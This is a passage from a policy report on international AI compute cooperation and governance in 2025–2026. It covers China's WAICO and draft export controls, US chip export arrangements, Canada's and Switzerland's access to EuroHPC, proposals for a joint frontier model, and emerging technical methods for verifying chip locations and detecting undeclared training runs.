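China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Another eight acceded shortly afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among the founders.

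WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. After the signing, it was still settling its leadership and governance, so it was unclear how members would vote or who would fund it. A dominant member may control a treaty body or leave other members with real influence. In EuroHPC, for example, the European Commission holds half the votes, but the states still have real influence over what it buys.

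Prokerala's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, an AI weather system for 30 countries, and AI application centres that China would set up with ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and the BRICS group. These are China's commitments rather than WAICO's, so WAICO's members may have no say in who benefits. China also takes part in the UN's separate network of AI training centres.

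None of these offers includes a stated number of chips or GPU-hours. That may not be a serious defect, since a working weather forecast is more useful to a farmer than supercomputer time. But if China runs the weather models on its own machines, the 30 countries will only receive the forecasts. They would learn more, and be less vulnerable to a policy change in Beijing, if they could also run the system themselves.

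The 5,000 training places are also a modest number. Divided among WAICO's first 37 members, including China, they come to about 135 each, and China has offered them to developing countries in general.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after the ceremony in Shanghai, China published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters would need a licence for the restricted technologies.

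The bans on AI models and agents are narrow. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Few foreign customers could have expected to buy this technology. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips with stacked components, which matters to any country hoping for an alternative to American chips.

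For ordinary users, the important distinction is between receiving a technology and using it remotely. China's controls would cover installing a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad, but *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they would not cover access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send requests to a model. A WAICO member could therefore keep using a model hosted in China, but might need Beijing's approval to host the same model at home. By contrast, the United States now restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips as well as chip sales.

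The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public in open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. This exemption is large because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of their models. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, and neither government can take it back. The exemption may not cover the next generation of models, though. Chinese companies have not yet made those models public, so releasing them might need one of the simplified licences, and officials can be slow or change their minds.

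China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Although the list is still a draft, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared. WAICO's other members have no formal say in what stays on the list.

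### Who makes the decisions

The diffusion rule, the November licence rule and China's draft list are each the policy of one government. The other arrangements involve partners, but leave them with little to decide:

| | Who pays | Who joins | Who allocates compute | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American exports programme | Foreign buyers, perhaps with US federal finance | Groups of companies that US officials approve | Buyers choose a package, and Washington licenses chips for countries that need a licence | US export officials |
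| Pax Silica | Each member, for its own projects | Governments that sign the declaration | Nobody, as there is no shared compute | No known procedure |
| Qatar agreement | QAI and US data-centre operators | Qatar alone | Washington sets the limits, and the operators give out the time | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| WAICO | Not yet known | Governments that accept the founding agreement | Nobody so far | Not yet settled |

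WAICO could still become a full compute consortium, because it has member states and is building an institution, but it would need shared machines and a rule for dividing time on them. Pax Silica has many of the right members for governing the supply of chips, but would need to give them a vote on some decisions. The American exports programme is the furthest of the three from being a consortium, although the word appears in its rules.

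### The case for deals led by one power

Supporters of the American approach cite security, speed and money. A single government with a licensing office can write conditions into every licence and cut off a buyer who breaks them. EuroHPC can't do that to a company that owns its chips. William Kimmitt, the US under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in a statement from the International Trade Administration (2026) that the exports programme would help build the next generation of AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". The approach appeals to governments that trust Washington because they get proven equipment from a supplier with a strong incentive to keep it working.

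The most convincing part of this approach is the money behind it. Qatar and the American operators would buy chips worth tens of billions of dollars, while the UN's fund for poorer countries has no known contributions and the EU has made a firm commitment of only €1 billion to the gigafactories. Private investors will pay for capacity on this scale if they expect customers. But they invest where there is demand and cheap energy, so the approach helps Qatar much more than Lesotho.

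Headlines overstate the evidence on speed. President Trump announced an economic partnership with Qatar in May 2025, and the chip agreement followed eighteen months later. EuroHPC took about twenty months from choosing Finland as the site for LUMI-AI to announcing the contract. The Qatar agreement covers far more chips, but LUMI-AI has a builder, a price and an expected opening date.

### Dependence and rival blocs

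The critics' first worry is dependence, and the past two years support them. The United States announced worldwide quotas and abandoned them within four months. It welcomed Singapore into Pax Silica and then required licences for its chips within a year. China founded an organisation for AI cooperation and drafted its export controls three months later. Each decision had its reasons, but such frequent changes would have made it hard for a ministry to plan a data centre meant to last fifteen years.

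The 90-day deadline in the November rule shows that the US government can attach new conditions to a data centre after it has opened, although installed chips are harder to take away than future chips are to withhold.

Another fear is that countries will have to choose a side. IANS warned in August that the rivalry could create parallel digital worlds, one centered on Washington and the other on Beijing. The American export packages exclude Chinese technology, which makes such a split more likely. The division is incomplete so far, as Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, and IANS reported that other countries might do the same.

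The rules also leave room to combine American chips with Chinese models. The November rule restricts computing power for Chinese companies, but it does not restrict others from using a published Chinese model. If it could get American chips, a university in Kazakhstan could download DeepSeek's weights, run them on those chips and adapt them to Kazakh without help from either government's grouping.

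## How outsiders and mid-sized economies have sought shared compute, 2025 to 2026

Many governments outside the United States, China and the EU want computing power that one foreign government can't cut off. Pax Silica has no shared machine, and networks like ICAIN depend on the computing capacity their hosts can spare. Since 2025 some of these countries have joined Europe's supercomputing pool or begun linking their own centres to it, and some researchers want them to train large models together. Canada has gained the most so far, because its researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER.

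### Canada joins EuroHPC

Canada became EuroHPC's 39th participating state on 30 October 2026, at a summit with the EU in Montréal. According to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026), the country will have access to EuroHPC's supercomputers, AI systems and quantum computers. EuroHPC already included non-EU countries such as Britain, Israel and Turkey. The Logic reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said the EU wanted Canada to be the first "offshore" member.

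Like Norway, Canada should get a vote on some EuroHPC decisions, though not on where the next machines go.

*Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises "researchers, innovators and businesses" access to JUPITER. According to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026), this means they can apply for access. Canada is not publicly known to have paid towards JUPITER, so Canadians will probably compete for the EU's share of the computing time, like researchers from member states that did not co-finance the machine. It is also unclear what Canada pays for membership in the supercomputer program.

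Non-EU countries' membership of EuroHPC may not be permanent, because they generally need an association agreement with one of the EU programmes that fund it. Canada has had one since 2024 with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which ends in 2027. Canada and the EU have agreed to negotiate Canadian participation in its successor, but Canada's place in EuroHPC could be in doubt if those talks fail.

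### Will Canada share its own machine?

Canada is planning a public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme and expects to choose a lead organisation early in 2027. If the whole sum went on construction at New Carlisle's cost per chip, it would pay for roughly 13,000 H100s, more than half the number of chips in JUPITER. European researchers would gain a good deal from access to a machine of that size.

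In December 2025, while Canada was still considering the EU's offer, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the supercomputer was for Canadian research and development first (Osman, 2025, *Canada's supercomputer is for Canadian research and development first, says AI Minister*). By the Montréal summit, Solomon was open to making it part of the European network once it was built. Canada could do both by serving its own researchers first and offering Europeans the remaining capacity, but Solomon's openness in an interview did not commit Canada to providing any computing hours.

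Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) doesn't settle the question. It adopts reciprocity for industrial sectors where the two sides choose to cooperate closely, and separately promises joint work on cloud and computing infrastructure. The machines EuroHPC buys must also be in an EU country, so Canada would need some other arrangement, such as setting aside a published number of GPU-hours for European applicants. Without that or a substantial payment, European taxpayers may complain, as PRACE's hosts once did, about paying for other countries' science.

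Canada had already tried working bilaterally with Britain. In January 2024 the two countries signed a memorandum on AI compute that included "exploring opportunities" to give researchers and industry secure, affordable access. Nearly two years later, Canada's Digital Research Alliance and EPCC, the supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, signed a second memorandum on delivering large-scale compute for research (EPCC, 2025). These agreements may lead to useful cooperation between engineers, but EuroHPC has supercomputers and a working procedure for applying to use them.

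Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Politico that compute cooperation is an obvious early step for middle powers, but that for now it "doesn't put a dent into the actual dependence" on the United States (quoted in Slashdot's *Canada to Join EU Network of Supercomputers*, 2026). His objection is about the quantity of compute. Letting Canadians use JUPITER divides the same chips among more applicants, and only building new machines adds chips. Cooperation can still help a Canadian laboratory that has no large machine.

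### Switzerland's exclusion and return

Switzerland had plenty to offer Europe's AI projects, with ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Alps supercomputer, then the seventh most powerful in the world. But its talks with the EU on a general framework agreement broke down in 2021, and its researchers lost much of their access to EU programmes. They regained some of it at the start of 2025.

A month later the European Commission announced the AI gigafactories as a "CERN for AI". Switzerland had reason to expect an invitation because it hosts CERN. But a Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was "normally" aimed at EU countries and that the comparison with CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI research institute in Lugano, thought Swiss access would depend "solely on political choices". The Swiss government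 had not yet started talks with Brussels about a role.

Switzerland's position has improved a great deal since then:

- In October 2025 EuroHPC chose it to host an AI factory antenna, HEARTS, which specialises in meteorology, as GGBA (2025) reports. It was one of six non-EU countries among the 13 selected, according to Digital Watch's *EU expands AI reach through new antenna network*.
- On 10 November 2025 Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement that associated the country with Horizon Europe and with Digital Europe, the EU's programme for deploying digital technology, backdated to 1 January. The details are in SERI's *Status update* (2025) for November, from the Swiss state secretariat for research.
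- By 12 December the Commission had finished vetting the country for sensitive research. SERI's *Status update* (2025) for December records full access to Horizon Europe's restricted calls for 2026 and 2027, including those on AI and quantum technology.

Switzerland takes part in EuroHPC, according to Politico's October 2026 report on Canada. Swiss laboratories can now lead EU projects on AI models. The remaining barriers are narrower: cybersecurity and semiconductor projects under Digital Europe are still closed to Swiss applicants, according to SERI's *Horizon package 2021–2027*, and a gigafactory has to be on EU territory.

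The EU had reasons to limit outsiders' access. Full members contribute money and accept obligations that outsiders don't, and a government that gets the benefits without an agreement has less reason to sign one. The EU may also want to protect technology it considers strategic. But Swiss researchers were shut out in 2024 because of a dispute about Switzerland's whole relationship with the EU, which they could do nothing to resolve, even though they were as capable then as in 2026. Any country that relies on EuroHPC, including Canada, is exposed to this kind of risk.

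Switzerland could wait a few years because it owned the Alps supercomputer and had already paid for a share of LUMI. The wait would have been much harder for a country without its own machine.

### A network for Latin America

The EU's supercomputing network with Latin America and the Caribbean connects countries that are not EuroHPC members. According to EuroHPC JU's *Europe and Latin America strengthen digital ties with High-Performance Computing and AI* (2026), the work began in August 2026 and will last two years. It focuses on Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Uruguay, and more countries may join later.

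Seven European institutions run the project. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates them, and the others include Jülich in Germany, which hosts JUPITER, and CSC, which operates LUMI. Latin American researchers have no guaranteed hours on these centres' excellent machines, and the network's declared aims are mostly about other things. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes the objective as making better use of supercomputers already in Latin America and connecting them with Europe's, alongside training and scientific collaboration. INESC TEC, the Portuguese member, also aims to increase Latin American researchers' access to EuroHPC machines.

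For now, this is mainly a training and coordination project that may lead to computing time. It could do so fairly cheaply, since non-European teams can already use LUMI as partners in a European-led project. A researcher in Montevideo with no European contacts can't make much use of that route, so a network that introduces people might help more than a small grant of computing hours.

EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* gives an initial budget of €3 million. According to the European Commission, the budget has since grown to €15 million, funded by the EU, Spain and Brazil. That is about €1 million per country per year over seven countries and two years. If each country spent all of its share on renting GPUs at €2 an hour, it would get roughly 500,000 GPU-hours a year, about as many as one large Swiss grant provides. Staff, travel and courses will use up a good part of the money.

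Latin America also has its own supercomputers to share. When EEAS described the €3 million plan, Brazil had eight on the TOP500 list. SCALAC, a regional computing association, is setting up a shared test service at centres in nine countries, according to the BELLA Programme, which provides the fibre-optic links to Europe. To share supercomputers across borders, the Latin American centres would have to agree on who gets time and who pays. The seven institutions that run the EU project are all European, whereas ICAIN had an African organisation among its founders.

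### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

Building a model together is harder than sharing a supercomputer for separate projects, because everyone must agree on the data, the design and who may use the result. The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC), founded in 2023, brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories from many countries to develop very large AI models for science. American institutions take part, which gives the consortium more expertise but makes it poorly suited to achieving independence from the United States.

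In May 2026 the EU launched EuroTPC, a three-year project to better organise European participation in the consortium, with five partners and just under €1.5 million in EU funding. EuroHPC JU's *New EuroHPC Project to Strengthen Europe's Role in AI for Science* (2026) lists a European office, a roadmap, workshops, hackathons, and a framework for representing Europe in the consortium's strategic decisions. The funding covers coordination, so any computing time has to come from elsewhere.

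A rough calculation shows how much time that could be. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. For a model with 10¹² parameters:

6 operations × 10¹² parameters × 2×10¹³ tokens = 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, this takes about 83 million GPU-hours, or around €170 million at €2 an hour. EuroTPC's whole budget would cover less than 1% of it. Some trillion-parameter designs would cost far less because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Even at a tenth of the price, somebody would have to persuade several supercomputing centres to set aside millions of GPU-hours that their own scientists want.

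Three of EuroTPC's five partners, the centres in Barcelona, Finland and Italy, also belong to the Latin American network. Europe seems to rely on the same few institutions for its international projects, and these institutions may run short of staff before they run short of machines.

### Training one model in several countries

One way to pool compute without moving anyone's data is to train a single model at several sites. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, the article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol in England. They are to work on federated learning, which goes roughly like this:

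1. Each site receives a copy of the same model.
2. It trains its copy for a while on its own data.
3. It sends the changes in the model's parameters, without the data, to a coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats.

The method must work over slow connections between the sites. For a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, a full set of changes is two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a good research link of 100 gigabits per second. If the sites exchanged changes after every ten-second training step, their chips would be idle about 94% of the time. If each site trained alone for an hour between exchanges, idle time would fall to about 4%. But the sites' copies of the model would diverge during that hour, and averaging them may give a worse model than continuous exchange would have. Engineers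 can reduce this trade-off, though not remove it, by shrinking the updates or sending them while training continues.

The article overstates its case when it treats the French–British work as proof that worries about sending data abroad "need not be obstacles". The raw data stays at home, but researchers have shown that both the parameter changes and the finished model can reveal some of the training examples. In the simplest version, every site also holds a full copy of the model, so the model is only as secure against theft as the least secure site. The article describes the collaboration's approach and future focus but doesn't report a large model that the partners have trained together, so for now it is evidence only that two countries want to test the method.

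### The case for a joint frontier model

The OECD article argues for a coalition of mid-sized economies that would train AI models together. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI can lose access whenever the supplier or its government chooses, but one that avoids AI may fall behind in science, industry and defence. Joint training might let members escape both risks.

Proponents say training a model is like writing a book, and using it is like printing copies. Training takes a large fixed effort however many people use the model, so it makes sense for countries to share that work. Each country can then run the finished model on its own machines, in proportion to its demand, and keep sensitive uses within its borders.

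This is a good argument for sharing the cost of training, but running models already uses most of the world's AI compute. A country that helped pay for a joint model would still have to buy or rent chips to use it widely.

The proponents also argue that the talent is available. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left those countries for jobs in California. Some might return for a well-funded public project, and many have said they dislike developing AI behind closed doors, but they would give up very high pay and larger clusters.

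### Testing the claim against compute and cost

On paper, the coalition's compute looks adequate, since the mid-sized economies together may have as much as a typical leading AI developer. According to the OECD article, the United States had nearly three-quarters of world capacity in October 2025, China 15% and Europe 5%, which leaves about 10% for all countries outside the United States and China, including Europe. Epoch AI's researchers put that share at about 18%. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, an average of under 10% each.

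A leading developer can decide on its own to put a large part of its chips on one project. The coalition's chips belong to many companies, universities and governments and are busy with other work. The part that governments control directly is much smaller. The figures below estimate what one public machine, JUPITER, could do with its 24,000 GPUs. They treat the GPUs as H100s and assume, as before, that training uses 40% of their peak speed. The last column assumes use of 20% of the machine, the most that EuroHPC's access route for AI projects offered in 2024.

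| Training run | Rental at €2 per GPU-hour | Time on all of JUPITER | Time on a fifth of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | €140 million | 4 months | 20 months |
| A trillion-parameter model, 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP | €170 million | 5 months | 2 years |
| Grok 4, 5×10²⁶ FLOP | €700 million | 20 months | More than 8 years |

A consortium could afford a single training run. If ten countries split the cost of the smallest of these, each would pay €14 million, less than Norway is spending on LUMI-AI. If Anthropic can train leading models with under 10²⁶ FLOP, a public consortium could, in principle, supply that much compute.

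Most of the difficulty lies outside the final training run. Frontier developers spend heavily on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and this work makes a smaller final run sufficient. A coalition that copied only the final run would get a weaker model. The plan for a European CERN for AI budgeted €30–35 billion over three years for a whole institution, about 200 times the cost of the smallest run in the table. Training costs have also been growing 3.5-fold a year, and if that continued, a €700 million run would become one of about €8.6 billion in two years.

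According to the OECD article, new machines would close the gap, including five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. But no site in the tender that followed is due before mid-2028, and most could start with as few as 25,000 chips.

### The model that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, create a different problem for the coalition. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

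A joint project would have to lag by less than three months to give its members a more capable model than they could get for free. Public consortia don't work that fast. EuroHPC took more than three months just to go from choosing LUMI-AI's site to calling for tenders. DeepSeek and Mistral, which proponents cite as evidence that clever design can make up for a smaller budget, each had a single management and could change plans quickly. Both also publish model weights, so their success means a coalition would have more free models to compete with.

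Canada has been trying a commercial version. During the Montréal summit it announced a stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI company that is effectively acquiring Germany's Aleph Alpha. The merged company can decide what to train without convening a board of governments, but its shareholders will expect it to earn money, and it may neglect unprofitable uses that matter to governments.

### Resilience and bargaining power

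Proponents can accept much of this, because beating the best American model is not their main aim. Reliability, systems that governments can audit, and control over sensitive uses "may prove more valuable" to members than matching every frontier benchmark. Proponents fear losing access, and a model six months or a year behind the frontier could be a perfectly good backup if that happened.

A country that relies on freely downloadable models could lose access to new ones if a developer decides not to publish its next model or fails to get a Chinese export licence for it. Governments that had only adapted other people's models would then have to learn to train one from scratch. A coalition that trained a 10²⁶-FLOP model every year or two would keep a team with those skills, and EuroHPC's members could supply the computing time.

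Having that alternative gives a government bargaining power, because it can refuse a supplier that raises its prices or attaches political conditions. The threat to refuse is believable only if the substitute is close enough to the frontier, and how close it must be is the main point in dispute. A tax office could probably run for years on an older model, but an agency defending networks against attackers who use the newest models could not. A coalition might therefore gain much more leverage over suppliers of office software than over suppliers of cyber defence. Leicht's dismissal of efforts short of the frontier as "sovereignty theatre" is more convincing for cyber defence than for the tax office.

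Even a successful coalition would still need American chips, though it would depend less on American models. Its existing machines would keep working through a dispute, which would protect it for a few years. After that, Canada and the EU would depend on the US government for replacements, despite having tried to avoid that dependence.

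## Monitoring and limiting what shared computing is used for, 2023 to 2026

No international consortium appears to have monitored or capped large AI training across its members' data centres. EuroHPC counts the hours people use on its own machines, and the United States attaches conditions to the chips it lets other countries buy, but neither practice gives a group of states shared information about who is training which models.

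Tools for monitoring what computing is used for improved quickly in 2026. Researchers showed that a sensor clamped around a chip's power cable can usually detect when the chip is training a model. But they tested only one chip, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

### Reporting duties in the United States and Europe

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report current and planned training of powerful models, who held the models' weights, the results of safety tests and any large computing cluster they acquired, according to Mondaq (2023), a legal news site. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a cluster counted as large if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

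The threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, enough to complete a 10²⁶-FLOP training run in a month. JUPITER, with 24,000 chips, would have fallen well below it.

The order also covered foreigners who rent American machines. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, reproduced by Justia (2024), that would require US cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order's reporting duties ended when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The licence rule of November 2026 again restricts foreign customers, but only those based in China and other embargoed countries.

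In Europe, the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate such models and fine their developers.

A shared registry would differ from these laws in several ways. The American reports went to one government, which had no duty to share them with others, and a president could end them alone. The European notices cover models, so they don't show where the chips are. A company with data centres on three continents may have to file a different report with each government, or none at all, and nobody totals the figures.

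The figures also come from the companies. Ansari found that the United States, the EU and Britain had all relied on self-reported training compute, and none had an independent technical way to check it. The American order showed that a government can run a reporting system for clusters, but nobody tested whether the system would have caught a company that lied.

### How ready the checks are

A joint registry would have to locate chips, identify their users, measure what the chips do, and confirm the owners' declarations without exposing secrets. Ansari sorts 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by readiness, from those governments could use today to those that are purely speculative. The methods a treaty would need most are generally the least ready.

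| Step | Usable now | Prototype or early development | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Site inspections and trade records | Timed signals and hardware fingerprints | An international chip register |
| Identify users | Customer checks by individual companies | Audits of those checks | A way to combine records across companies and countries |
| Measure use | Billing records and power meters | Sensors that recognise training | Tamper-resistant counters on chips |
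| Confirm declarations | Visits to declared sites | Signed reports from single chips | Proof covering a whole training run |

### Locating the chips

The most developed remote method for checking a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known address sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers together can narrow down its position.

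Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost of verifying chips' locations at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers, far less than the €4–5 billion that a single gigafactory needs. A rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a rival method that uses mobile networks, points out that Nvidia's system is optional and only reports a location, so somebody else has to act on the report.

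Public accounts conflict on whether the industry considers chip tracking practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing. A published trial across many working data centres would be better evidence than either statement.

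The Chip Security Act passed a House committee unanimously in March, and by November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence act. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the United States will learn where exported American chips are, but other countries may not have access to that information.

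Using timed signals to locate a chip also works only if the right chip responds. Chips identify themselves with secret keys, which a well-equipped laboratory might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) therefore tried to recognise chips by tiny manufacturing differences. They ran the same program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s and matched 98.8% of the results to the right chip, or 100% when they ran it twice.

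The program takes 2.9 seconds, which is long for a method that depends on milliseconds. If its running time varied by just 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel more than 4,000 kilometres each way. So the fingerprint is better evidence of a chip's identity than of its location, at least until someone makes the program faster or its timing very regular.

Physical checks are simpler but not foolproof. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

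They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a place such as a US embassy within 24–48 hours. If one chip in twenty had left a site, a request for 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one missing chip. An international version would need a neutral place to send them, since few governments outside America's alliances would want to hand chips to a US embassy.

Chips already in data centres are another problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that a secure add-on would take one or two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

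### Identifying the users

Cloud companies already collect names, payments and chip-hours for billing. Finding out who owns the customer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald recommend automated searches of company records to find hidden links to banned buyers, followed by independent audits of how well sellers carry out these searches. The US has no accreditation system for such auditors yet. The searches are most useful before a sale, because they don't show who uses the chips a year later.

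Ansari considers identity checks technically straightforward for any one company. However, a customer can split work among companies in different countries, so that each sees only part of it. One remedy is for companies to count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data, and issue a warning well before a legal threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 7 million H100-hours, so a company could send a warning at 700,000. But somebody would have to add up the counts from different companies, and no international body has the authority to collect them.

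### Measuring what the chips do

Training and running a model draw power differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly steady rhythm. A single chip's power use also dips briefly when it updates the model's parameters. Answering users' questions produces a less regular pattern.

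Four studies from 2026 tried to detect the difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. These don't reveal the user's code or data, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness with a probe that an auditor could own, clamped around a chip's power cable. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre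 Power*, moved the meter to the edge of the data centre, where it would be much easier to install.

| Study | Equipment tested | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of GPU | 98% accuracy | 43% of disguised training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 1,610 short recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200, 23 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden episodes detected | Silent failure if the operator corrupts the reference recording |
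| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | At least 87% of disguised runs caught within a day |

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested such detectors against deliberate evasion. These studies have begun to do so, with encouraging results. Kimpson's detector typically flagged hidden training three seconds after it began. Its weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, because an operator who tampers with the recording can cause the detector to accept training. Kimpson suggests running some known training as a test, which exposes some of these failures but not all.

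False alarms become a serious problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 25,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,800 an hour. This estimate rests on only one alarm, but inspectors would clearly have to look for patterns across many chips. A single meter for the whole site avoids this problem, but Kimpson and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated power data. It also reacts to any other work whose power use has a rhythm similar to that of AI training.

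In small-scale training, the most effective way to disguise a run from the site meter required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. If the same overhead applied to a 10²⁶-FLOP run, the rental cost would rise from about €140 million to between €270 million and €510 million. This might discourage a company, but a government that badly wanted the model would probably pay.

None of these detectors measures how much training has taken place, which is necessary to enforce a cap on FLOP. H100s have counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip controls, and that these would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies started now, the controls would be common between 2032 and 2034.

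### Confirming a declaration without exposing secrets

An operator could easily prove what its chips are doing by letting inspectors read everything, but this would reveal its models and its customers' data. Newer chips can produce signed reports about the software they run, but according to Ansari, this doesn't yet work for the thousands of linked chips in a frontier training run. Another method, which still needs basic research, is for developers to save snapshots during training so that inspectors can repeat short stretches of it on a computer both sides trust.

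Belfield describes a check that would reveal less, showing only whether a chip is occupied and not what it is working on. An auditor sends small problems to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

The most detailed recent design comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It works as follows:

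1. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data.
3. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspector receives, so neither has to trust the other's processor.
4. The inspector later picks records at random, and a guarded facility checks whether the declared work would have produced them.

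If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far it is only a design. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre over the cables. It would not directly stop the work, and it could not find undeclared data centres.

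A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off their chips where the available checks can't rule out prohibited training, and inspectors to confirm that the chips stay off. The checks are so immature that applying this rule today could shut down much of the world's AI industry. Governments would be unlikely to sign before the checks improve.

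### Why an operator can enforce more than an inspector

The working schemes use much weaker checks, but they have power over their users. Reviewers read each proposal before the work starts. The terms of use set out what is allowed, with EuroHPC's focusing on civilian work, and the computing centre can stop a job or close an account. Ansari rates account suspension as ready to use because cloud companies already do it routinely.

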